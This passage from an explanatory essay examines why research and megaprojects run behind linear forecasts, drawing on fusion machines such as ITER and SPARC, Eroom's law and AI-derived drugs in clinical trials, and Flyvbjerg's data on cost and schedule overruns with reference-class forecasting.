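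### A record that stopped rising

While budgets fell, power gain (Q) rose more than 10,000-fold in the 14 years after the 1976 plan, according to Baldwin and colleagues. It doubled about every 13 months, close to the rate at which finished sequence grew in the genome project's last five years. In 1988 TFTR reached the equivalent of Q = 0.5, and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England soon reached 0.8. Researchers ran both experiments with deuterium and calculated what the full fuel mixture would have produced. Someone who extended the trend from there would have expected Q = 10 by about 1994.

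TFTR set the tokamak record for the triple product in 1996. JET set the tokamak record for Q in 1997, at about two-thirds. Both records still stood when Wurzel and Hsu updated their survey in August 2025.

Baldwin and colleagues saw the danger in 1990. The gains of the 1980s came from machines that governments had started more than a decade earlier, before US funding fell, and nobody had begun comparable ones since. Q in 1990 therefore reflected the budgets of the 1970s. A planner who used it to measure the programme's condition at the time would have been badly wrong about the next 30 years.

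Other measures of tokamak performance kept rising after 1997. JET released a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy in a single experiment in 2021 and 69 megajoules in 2023. Its Q in those experiments was 0.33 and 0.37, about half the 1997 figure, because the researchers were aiming for longer pulses and testing methods for a larger machine. Alcator C-Mod, a smaller tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set the record for plasma pressure on its final day of operation in 2016. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) reports that this record still stood ten years later.

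The first machine to pass break-even was a laser, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California. It reached a Q of 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025, a doubling time of about 19 months. By then, eight of its shots had exceeded a Q of 1.

The energy input in NIF's Q is only the laser light that reaches the target. To deliver about 2 megajoules of light, the facility draws about 300 megajoules of electricity, so its best shot released about 3% as much energy as the facility used, and released it as heat. A laser power plant would also have to fire several times a second, while NIF fires about once a day. More efficient lasers exist, and NIF's designers were not trying to build a power plant. The results are strong evidence that controlled fusion can release more energy than it takes to start it, but much weaker evidence about when anyone will sell the electricity.

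### One lesson per machine

To learn how a larger plasma behaves, fusion researchers usually have to wait for someone to build a larger machine. The build-and-learn cycle is the time from the decision to build one machine to the results that the designers of the next one need. A project that needs several machines in turn takes roughly the number of machines multiplied by the cycle time.

The 1976 reference path called for three tokamaks after TFTR: a test reactor built from 1979 to 1985, an experimental power reactor built from 1985 to 1991, and a demonstration reactor built from 1991 to 1998. Construction of each machine was to begin in the year the previous one opened, which left almost no time to learn from one machine before committing to the next. Three years of experiments on each of the first two would have delayed completion of the demonstration reactor from 1998 to 2004. If each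 machine had also taken ten years to build, the demonstration reactor would have been finished in 2015.

In the genome project, by contrast, a sequencing centre could install a better machine and see the benefit within months. Fusion researchers have also gained better tools, including much faster computers. These help them analyse a finished experiment and simulate the next one, but those steps take up only part of the cycle. A programme with three machines left to build has about three chances to put what it has learned into hardware, however fast its computers improve. Smooth growth at a rate g describes such a programme poorly, and a planner would do better to ask how long one cycle takes and what could shorten it.

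### ITER's receding start

The largest machine in this sequence is ITER, a tokamak that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US are building in the south of France. Its main goal is Q = 10. The project grew out of talks between US and Soviet leaders in 1985, and in 1990 Baldwin and colleagues thought the machine might operate soon after the turn of the century. The partners signed their agreement in 2006 and have since reset the schedule three times.

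| Schedule set in | Start of operation | Years ahead | Deuterium–tritium operation | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 | 15 |

In the 18 years from 2006 to 2024, the start date moved back by 18 years. By the test above, underfunding can't be the whole explanation, because the partners were spending billions and building throughout. New work was added about as fast as they completed the old, as happens on many very large construction projects.

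The start dates are not strictly comparable. Under the 2016 schedule, ITER would have started with a brief test of an incomplete machine, while the 2024 schedule starts later with a more complete machine and goes straight into research. The dates for deuterium–tritium operation are a fairer guide. They slipped by 12 years between 2010 and 2024, which is slightly better than the start dates but still means that the planned operation came only two years closer in that time.

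Recent progress has been quicker than planned. The vacuum vessel, which will hold the plasma, consists of nine sectors. Workers lower each sector into place with its magnets, as a module weighing well over 1,000 tonnes. They installed the sixth in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) says the last two will be installed by mid-2027 at the latest. This is a good sign for the 2024 schedule, but the number of modules is another stand-in measure, since research operation is still about eight years away with 78% of them in place.

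### Stronger magnets and SPARC

A smaller machine might shorten the long cycle, since it should be cheaper and quicker to build. Magnet strength has limited how small a machine can be. The plasma pressure that a tokamak can hold rises roughly with the square of its magnetic field, and Graziano explains that fusion power rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field therefore gives about 16 times as much fusion power per cubic metre.

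High-temperature superconductors make this possible because they carry large currents without resistance in magnetic fields that would stop older superconductors from working. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT in 2018, is using them to build a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC's main field can reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER. By the fourth-power rule, this allows nearly 30 times the power density. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) gives SPARC's predicted output as 50 to 100 MW, with a Q above 10.

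The new magnets have done well. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article for the company's own site, reports that reviewers of the early design mostly doubted that anyone could build them. A large prototype worked in 2021. By August 2026 the company had tested 13 of the 18 main magnets and found that they performed almost identically.

The schedule has slipped, but far less than ITER's. In 2018 the company planned to have SPARC running in 2025. In January 2026 its chief executive told Blum that the machine would be nearly complete by the end of the year and would produce its first plasma in 2027. According to Fusion Energy Base, he said at the end of July that it was about 80% built and that construction would finish in early to mid-2027. First plasma has slipped two years in eight, or three months per year. If the company meets the current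 date, it will have taken nine years from its founding to an operating machine, compared with the 28 years ITER is due to take from the signing of its agreement.

SPARC is also the closest test so far of the claim that fusion only lacked money. The company building it has raised $4 billion, so a failure to reach Q = 1 would be hard to blame on funding. Success would be less informative about whether past programs lacked only money, because the planners of 1976 could not have bought magnets like SPARC's.

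First plasma is only a low-power test, and the operators will raise the power in stages afterwards, so it will not show what Q the machine can reach. Shankland argues that a machine designed for Q > 10 can miss its target by a wide margin and still exceed Q = 1. That is a reasonable argument for expecting break-even, but a weaker one for expecting Q = 10, where the plasma provides two-thirds of its own heating. No tokamak has operated in that range.

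The step from SPARC to a power plant has the same gaps as in 1985. In its slides, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2025) sorts the questions SPARC will help answer into two groups. Some have an expected answer, such as how well the plasma holds its heat. For others, present solutions don't scale up to a plant or the data are missing. One question in the second group is how to carry away the exhaust heat, which a compact machine concentrates on a small area.

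The company plans to open its first plant, the 400 MW ARC in Virginia, in the early 2030s. This schedule is also conditional. It depends on further funding, since the company is putting all of its latest $1 billion into ARC and Fusion Energy Base notes that this won't cover the full cost. It also depends on a short interval between SPARC's results and ARC's opening. If SPARC passed break-even in 2028 and the company only then started six years of construction, ARC would open in 2034. To open much earlier, the company will have to commit to a design before experiments on SPARC have settled the open questions, as the planners of 1976 meant to do with each of their machines.

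## Bottlenecks and drug discovery

Fusion researchers get a larger machine once every decade or two. Drug researchers have had better tools almost every year since the 1950s, including the genome project's sequencing machines. Yet by 2010, each new drug required about 100 times as much research spending as in 1950, adjusted for inflation.

A drug project usually begins with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target, test the most promising ones in cells and animals, and pick a candidate for human trials. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dose in a small group. Phase II trials test for a benefit in patients, and Phase III trials test whether that benefit holds in many more patients. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve the drug.

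### Eroom's law

In 2012 the industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research and development, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, the number falls about a hundredfold in sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

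The tools improved enormously over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, repeat a list from a 2012 review.

| Work | Gain |
|---|---|
| Making drug-like molecules | About 800 times as many per chemist per year, over the 1980s and 1990s |
| Sequencing DNA | Over a billion times faster since the 1970s |
| Working out a protein's structure with X-rays | At least 1,000 times fewer hours than 50 years earlier |
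| Testing a library of compounds against a protein | 10 times cheaper since the mid-1990s |

Halving every nine years corresponds to d = 0.077 in the decline formula, and 1/d is about 13 years. On a constant budget, the industry would therefore never reach a goal more than 13 years away at its current pace. A goal that looked 5 years away would take 6.3 years, one that looked 10 years away would take 19, and one that looked 12 years away would take 33.

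To keep output steady under Eroom's law, drug companies had to raise spending by about 8% a year after inflation. Researchers in other fields have also spent more to maintain output. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts yearly approvals at 20 to 30 until around 2010. A planner who tracked only approvals would have seen a steady pace and no reason to worry.

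### Four explanations

The first of the four main causes named in the 2012 paper is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on every good drug that already exists, and the old ones become very cheap once their patents expire. Generics' share of US prescriptions rose from about a third in 1994 to over 90% today. This explanation fits the steady decline, because the stock of good, cheap drugs only grows. It also explains why companies moved away from infections and high blood pressure and toward diseases such as Alzheimer's. But a cheap rival makes a new drug less valuable without making it harder to find, so something else must explain why so many candidates for the remaining diseases fail.

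The second cause is the "cautious regulator". After the thalidomide disaster, Congress tightened the rules for drug approval in 1962, and later scandals led to further requirements. These rules surely raised the cost of trials. But the decline started in 1950, twelve years before the new law, and stopped around 2010 without a return to the old rules. Scannell says in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (Lubroth) that he might now rename this cause, since regulators probably reflect what the public expects. Doctors in the 1950s tried drugs on patients in ways that few people would accept now.

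The third cause, "throw money at it", is the habit of answering every problem with more staff and bigger budgets. If companies overspent because profits were high, efficiency should have stopped falling once profits came under pressure. Returns on drug research began to fall around 2000, and the decline in efficiency ended about ten years later. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence because genetic methods were also improving then. It is also hard to believe that waste alone could multiply costs by 100.

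The fourth cause, the "basic research brute-force bias", is the most directly relevant to forecasts based on better tools. It is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a drug's chances of success in people. Scannell and Bosley write that drug candidates are more likely to fail in trials today than they were in the 1970s. The failure rate should have fallen if the new tools had led to better candidates.

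### Amdahl's law

The fourth explanation implies that researchers sped up steps that were not holding them back. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967, for programs of which only part can run faster. In terms of a project,

total time = fixed part + accelerated part / speed-up

The part of a project that doesn't speed up is the bottleneck, because the total time can never fall below it. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, 4 of them for discovery. If discovery becomes ten times faster and the other 8 years stay the same, the total is 8 + 4/10 = 8.4 years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make development only 1.5 times as fast.

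The result is similar with real durations. The introduction to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing molecules, gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development and 10 to 15 years for the whole path. Another review, *AI in Drug Discovery*, gives 3 to 6 years as the usual time from choosing a target to the first human trial. Using the midpoint of that range, we get a whole path of 4.5 + 8.3 = 12.8 years.

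Picking the drug candidate takes up most of the first stage. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, companies that use AI pick one in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by conventional methods. The midpoints are 1.25 and 3.25 years, a 2.6-fold speed-up.

| What changes | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8 years | – |
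| Picking the candidate is 2.6 times faster | 10.8 years | 1.2 times |
| Picking the candidate is 10 times faster | 9.9 years | 1.3 times |
| All work before the first trial is instant | 8.3 years | 1.5 times |
| Only clinical development changes, and takes half as long | 8.7 years | 1.5 times |

Saving two years is still worthwhile, particularly for patients with a fatal disease. But halving the time spent on clinical development would save about as much as eliminating every earlier stage. The fixed part, clinical trials, is even longer for cancer drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases.

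The same arithmetic applies to money. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, cites a 2024 report for the US health department in which work before human trials makes up 7% of direct spending on a new drug. If that work were free, direct spending would fall by only 7%. The essay objects that small biotech companies usually sell a drug before Phase III, and that early work makes up about 30% of spending through Phase II, so cheaper discovery would benefit them greatly. This is a fair argument for investing in these companies, but patients get the drug only after someone has also paid for the later trials.

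Amdahl's law doesn't account for drug candidates that fail. Only about 7.9% of those that enter Phase I are approved, so the industry needs 12 or 13 of them for each new drug. Doubling the approval rate would halve the number needed, and faster discovery alone can't do that. The law also can't explain why efficiency fell a hundredfold, because in its formula speeding up a step may save little time but never makes the total longer. For efficiency to fall that far, the rest of the work must have become harder or the decisions must have become worse.

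### How well a test predicts results in patients

Scannell and Bosley argue that the decisions became worse. Researchers can't try thousands of molecules on patients, so they rank them with cheaper tests, such as tests on cells in a dish or on mice with an artificial version of the disease. A test's predictive validity is how closely its ranking matches the one that patients' results would give. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, ρ, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the test is useless.

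In the simplest form of their model, each candidate has two scores: Y, its result in the test, and R, how well it would do in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is ρ. Researchers advance a candidate if Y reaches a threshold y*, and it succeeds if R reaches a threshold r*. The share of advanced candidates that succeed is

P(Y ≥ y* and R ≥ r*) / P(Y ≥ y*)

Screening more molecules lets researchers be pickier, which raises the threshold y*, but only slowly. Researchers who advance 1 molecule in 100 can set it at 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and those who advance 1 in 1,000 can set it at 3.1. Only part of that advantage carries over to patients, because the average R of the chosen molecules is ρ times their average Y.

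Suppose 1 molecule in 100 would work in patients. The model then gives these chances that a chosen molecule works.

| Correlation ρ | 1,000 screened per choice | 100,000 screened per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 46% |

Raising the correlation ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 helps about as much as screening 100 times as many molecules. Scannell and Bosley's main result is that, over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation matters more than a tenfold change in the number screened, and can offset even a hundredfold change. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise.

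The table also shows that research can succeed less often even as its tools improve. If screening becomes 100 times cheaper but ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the success rate drops from 23% to 15%.

Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for a good one. In another of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a tenth of the molecules are good enough and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, researchers screen 14 molecules for each good one they find. With two tests at 0.7 they screen 33, and with three at 0.6 they screen 70. The molecules that pass the single good test also include a smaller share of duds than those that pass the weaker tests. A second test can even do harm if its results agree closely with the first test's but poorly with results in patients.

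Scannell and Bosley argue that predictive validity may have fallen because good tests become redundant once they have led to good drugs. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure responded to drugs much as people do, so researchers found excellent drugs for these conditions. Once the patents expired, companies had little reason to keep looking. The diseases that remain are largely the ones without good tests. People often say that the industry has already picked the low-hanging fruit, but Scannell and Bosley complain that this explanation tends to be circular, since the only evidence that a drug was easy to find is how little it cost to find. Their version at least identifies the easy targets without relying on cost, as diseases with a test that works.

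Companies also have weak incentives to build better tests. A firm can patent a molecule, but once it publishes early trial results, competitors learn which target works and can pursue it without having paid for the test. According to Scannell's essay, the roughly 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials in 2018 were chosen with cell and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

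In the model, a small fall in predictive validity would be enough to cancel huge gains in screening. Scannell and Bosley present the fall itself as a hypothesis, because the model can't establish that it happened. Nobody can measure ρ precisely, because that would mean giving many unpromising molecules to patients. The indirect evidence is fairly good, though. According to The Century of Biology, drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed. Genetic support comes from people rather than mice, so it should predict results in people better, and the success rates suggest that it does.

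### The recovery after 2010

The decline in drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues examined the change in a 2020 paper, which Scannell's essay summarises. Yearly approvals have roughly doubled, to about 50, and the number of drugs per billion dollars has risen modestly from its low point. Scannell tells Lubroth that the trend since 2010 has been flat overall. The Century of Biology says the decline has continued, but it cites Scannell as its source, so his own description seems safer.

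A planner in 2010 who extended 60 years of steady decline by another 15 would have expected drugs per dollar to fall by a further factor of three. The trend went flat instead, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three. This error is far smaller than the 170-fold error of the 2007 sequencing forecast, but it shows that a 60-year trend can stop without warning.

Ringel and colleagues' explanation for the recovery supports the argument about predictive validity. Genetic methods let researchers identify groups of patients whose disease has the same simple cause, often a single faulty gene, and build tests that reproduce that cause. Common diseases with many causes have benefited much less. So cheap sequencing eventually raised the output of drug research, but mainly where it improved the tests.

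The recovery is also smaller than it looks from the number of approvals, because each new drug now has fewer eligible patients on average. Measuring drugs per dollar gives a drug for 2,000 people the same weight as one for 20 million. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, though general inflation could account for roughly half of that increase. It also estimates that companies earned a 7.0% return on research in 2025, but only 2.9% without the new GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes.

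### AI-derived drugs in trials

An AI-derived drug is one for which AI helped to find the target, design the molecule or both. Counts differ because there is no agreed minimum for AI's contribution. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, published by Jayatunga and colleagues in 2024, was the first systematic count. It covered the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 that had completed Phase I succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 that had completed Phase II.

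The Phase I result is encouraging. *Redefining drug discovery* gives a historical success rate of 40% to 65%, and even allowing for chance, 21 out of 24 suggests a true rate of at least about 69%. But the FDA says about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, and compared with that the gain is much smaller. The 2024 paper argues that AI is good at designing drug-like molecules, meaning ones the body absorbs and tolerates. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object that most of these projects chose well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems were less likely anyway.

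Success in Phase II depends more on whether the target matters in the disease. AI-derived candidates succeeded in four of ten trials, close to the usual rate, which most reviews put at around 40% and BioSpace at 29%. With only ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 69%, so a large improvement and a decline are both possible. If the observed Phase I and Phase II rates held up, 35% of AI-derived candidates would reach Phase III, compared with 15% to 21% of conventional ones. Most of that gain would come from Phase I.

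Later sources have added little to these numbers. BioSpace gives figures similar to those from 2024, 80% to 90% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, but they come from the data firm PitchBook and probably rest on the same trials. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review, still relies on the original count. IntuitionLabs quotes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on one of the most advanced AI-derived drugs, according to which such drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others.

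No AI-derived drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus discovered and Takeda is developing. In a trial against an existing pill, Sotyktu, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide by mid-March 2027. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people disagree about whether that makes zasocitinib an AI drug. Because it acts on the same target as Sotyktu, which came to market in 2022, its success is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule but almost no evidence that they can find a better target.

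Rentosertib is a stronger test, because AI both suggested its target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. In a Phase II trial of 71 people in China, patients on higher doses did better. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced on 9 September that the first patient in its Phase III trial had received the drug.

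Other projects have gone less well. Bilodeau (2026) reports in the PharmaVoice article *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the company Recursion dropped several drugs because of disappointing results. Verge Genomics' AI-identified treatment for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. Recursion still has a promising drug for a hereditary bowel condition. The drug reduced patients' polyps by a median of 43% in three months. Takeda had already made the molecule, and AI proposed the new use.

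### What AI has shortened

AI has clearly shortened the step from target to candidate molecule. It may also have reduced Phase I failures, which saves money and some time. ProMarket concludes that AI has so far made almost no difference to the cost of trials or the failures within them, and the published counts are consistent with that.

No software can shorten some of the trial time. Patients in rentosertib's Phase III trial take the drug for 52 weeks, so the trial could not finish before September 2027 even if everyone had enrolled on the first day. Other parts look easier to shorten. The FDA's typical lengths for the three phases add up to at most about seven years, so some of the median 8.3 years must go to planning, raising money, regulatory review and waiting. Several companies are trying to use AI in those areas.

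Faster discovery may just add to the number of drug candidates waiting to be developed. The Century of Biology retells a story from Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio. When Liu offered a promising candidate to a large company, the company replied that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop.

AI could do much more if it improved predictions of what works in patients. Scannell, who is sceptical of most claims for AI in drug research, is enthusiastic about companies that start from human data or realistic tests and then use AI to do more with them. The model supports this, since a hundredfold increase in screening adds 23 percentage points to the success rate at a correlation of 0.5 but less than 1 point at 0.1. It is difficult to find out whether a new test has reached 0.5, because its developers have to compare its predictions with results in patients,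 which come from the same slow trials.

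## Growing work, rising difficulty and late megaprojects

In drug research, better tools save less time than planners expect because the slowest steps stay slow. Large construction projects, by contrast, usually run late because planners leave work out of the estimate, new work appears after the start, or the later parts take more effort than the early ones. Each of these makes the linear estimate too short.

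Planners can often use a project's records to tell apart causes that look alike from outside. If the task list grows because someone overlooked a task, the planner underestimated the job. If it grows because a client or regulator asks for more, the job has grown. If the list stays the same while each item takes longer than the last, the work is getting harder.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, people's habit of expecting their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished before the records ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, or 64% longer. Only 30% of the whole group finished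 by the date they had given as their best guess, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

Their guesses still contained information, since students who predicted a later date generally did finish later (the correlation was 0.77).

In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% concerned past experience and 3% concerned possible problems. They blamed temporary causes more for their own missed predictions than for a friend's lateness.

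Reminding people of their record barely helps unless they also have to apply it. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise with a deadline one or two weeks away. Students who got no reminder expected to finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Another group first had to describe how they might finish as close to the deadline as they usually did. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, so they were no longer too optimistic as a group. But their individual predictions were no more accurate, with an average error of 1.9 days compared with 1.8 without the reminder.

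A planner who measures the current speed avoids part of this problem, because the measured speed already includes past interruptions. But W, the planner's list of remaining work, can still be too optimistic. If a research team's list were as incomplete as the students' plans, a project estimated linearly at 10 years would take 16. That ratio comes from projects lasting weeks, so it is only an illustration. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse.

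### When the list keeps growing

Scope growth is the addition of work after a project has started. Let s be the amount of new work that appears for each unit of work the team finishes. The backlog then shrinks at a rate of r(1 − s), and the job takes

T = L / (1 − s)

If new work appears half as fast as the team finishes work, s is 0.5 and a 10-year job takes 20 years. After ten years the team has finished the original work, but five years' worth of new tasks has accumulated. While the team does those, another two and a half years' worth appears, and so on. With s at 0.8 the job takes 50 years, and with s at 1 it never ends. ITER, whose start date slipped by 18 years over an 18-year period, behaved like a project with s close to 1.

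Regular progress reports don't correct this error. In the 20-year example, the team has completed two-thirds of the known work by year ten, so linear extrapolation gives five more years, but the project needs ten. The estimate remains half the true remaining time until the project ends.

The benefit of faster tools depends on where new work comes from. Suppose the team doubles its speed. If finishing tasks uncovers new ones, as when a tunnel crew digs into bad rock, new tasks also arrive twice as fast and the job takes 10 years. If new tasks arrive at a fixed yearly rate, as with a steady flow of new safety rules, the job takes 6.7 years.

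Scope growth is common on large projects. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam, says that most projects change in scope between idea and completion, for reasons that include technical standards, safety and ground conditions. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* adds that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one its planners first costed. It is harder to say how much of a typical overrun comes from scope growth. The review *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes an analysis in which scope changes, delay and underestimated inflation together explained 40% to 90% of the overrun, a wide range that combines all three causes.

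The Sydney Opera House shows how easily people can confuse scope growth with underestimation. In 1957 its planners expected to finish it by early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes an account of the project from *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford. When the design won the competition, nobody had worked out how to build its curved shells or what would hold them up. The task list would have grown for years, but the building had needed those shells from the start, so most of the growth was work that the planners had left out.

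### Flyvbjerg's record of large projects

Flyvbjerg began collecting data in the 1990s because he could find no reliable figures on how often large projects meet their forecasts. His first dataset covered 258 transport projects. By 2023 he had data on more than 16,000 projects of over 20 kinds from 136 countries. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) puts the latest total at 22,000.

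Only 8.5% of the projects in the 2023 database met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The 0.5% figure had hardly changed by 2026. Many projects would fail this test even if forecasts were unbiased. If every project had an even chance of meeting each target, independently of the others, 25% would meet budget and schedule and 12.5% would meet all three. The real shares are far lower, even though late projects usually cost more too, which should make successes cluster and raise the shares above those figures.

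The table gives average cost overruns, adjusted for inflation. The figures for waste storage and the Olympics come from Friedemann's extracts, and those for energy come from *How big energy projects get done*.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel plants | 16% |
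| Wind power | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) analysed an earlier set of 2,062 public projects and found average cost overruns of 40% for rail, 36% for tunnels, 32% for bridges and 24% for roads, with no improvement over 86 years.

Schedule overruns matter more than cost overruns for a linear estimate, and they tend to be smaller. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common kind of nuclear plant, an annex published by the UK's National Infrastructure Commission gives a median schedule overrun of 40% and a mean of 61%. About 95% of these reactors were late. Their median cost overrun was 47%, but the mean was 95% because a minority of projects went extremely badly. The minority is even more extreme in information technology, where 18% of projects exceed their budget by at least 50%, and those projects exceed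 it by 447% on average.

### Reference-class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky recommended forecasting from the results of similar projects, as well as from the plan. Reference-class forecasting adjusts the estimate for a new project using the results of a reference class, which is a set of finished projects of the same kind. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) breaks it into three steps, illustrated below for a reactor that its builders expect to finish in 8 years.

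1. Choose the class. Here it is the 121 pressurised-water reactors for which the annex has schedule data.
2. Find the spread of results in the class. Half the reactors ran over by 40% or less, and the mean overrun was 61%.
3. Place the new project within that spread. This reactor has an even chance of taking 11.2 years or less, and its average expected time is 12.9 years.

A planner who needs more certainty allows for a larger overrun, chosen from the range of overruns on past projects. For British rail projects, planners who accepted a 50% risk of going over budget had to add 40% to the original estimate. In another transport category, 80% of projects ran over by no more than 32%, so adding 32% left a 20% risk.

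This version does not account for anything special about the new project. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a five-step method in which the team also makes its own estimate and judges how predictable such projects are. The team then moves its estimate towards the class average, and moves it further if such projects are hard to predict. Suppose the class average is 16 years, the team expects 10, and past estimates have correlated with results at 0.5. A simple correction gives 16 + 0.5 × (10 − 16) = 13 years.

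The method's main advantage is that planners don't have to know what will go wrong, because the results of finished projects already include the effects of strikes, bad rock and new regulations. There is some evidence that the method works. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite a comparison on real projects by Batselier and Vanhoucke, in which it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. However, the experiment with the computer exercise suggests a limit, since linking predictions to experience removed the average bias but left the individual errors as large as before.

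The choice of reference class can also determine the forecast, so someone who wants a particular date can probably find a class that supports it. A first fusion power plant, for example, might belong with nuclear reactors, which cost 120% more than planned on average, or with fossil fuel plants, which cost 16% more.

### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's explanation

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to optimism and to strategic misrepresentation, deliberately understating costs to win approval. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacks both his data and his explanation. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) answers these criticisms at length.

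The critics argue that Flyvbjerg inflates overruns by measuring them from the budget at the decision to build. They would measure from the budget when the contract is signed, which is usually later and closer to the final cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the later budget is right for judging contractors, but the earlier one shows whether the people who approved the project had good information. The earlier budget is also the better comparison for a funder deciding whether to begin a long research programme.

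Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object that the original 258 projects were not a representative sample. Flyvbjerg's team acknowledged this in 2002, but it thinks the true record is worse because managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their figures. The team's more convincing reply is that a study Love co-wrote found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian transport projects, compared with 86% in Flyvbjerg's transport data. Some agencies do much better. England's national roads company completed 138 major schemes between 2001 and 2016 with a typical overrun of 2.4%.

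The critics have a stronger argument about causes. They call the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy, and Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue in a follow-up paper, *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, that the planning fallacy is an inadequate explanation. Love gives more weight to changes in the project itself. Flyvbjerg and Bester answer that planners already know that scope changes and bad geology happen, so the root cause is the failure to allow for them. Allowing for such problems is reasonable advice for planners, but this answer makes the theory very hard to refute, because any overrun can count as a failure to allow for something.

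Overruns can also arise when estimates are unbiased. Suppose several projects would each cost 100, and honest estimators put a third of them at 70, a third at 100 and a third at 130. If the government builds only those with estimates of 100 or less, the average overrun is 21%, close to the 24% for roads. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that this kind of selection may affect their data. Selection alone seems less likely to explain the figures for nuclear plants or the Olympics.

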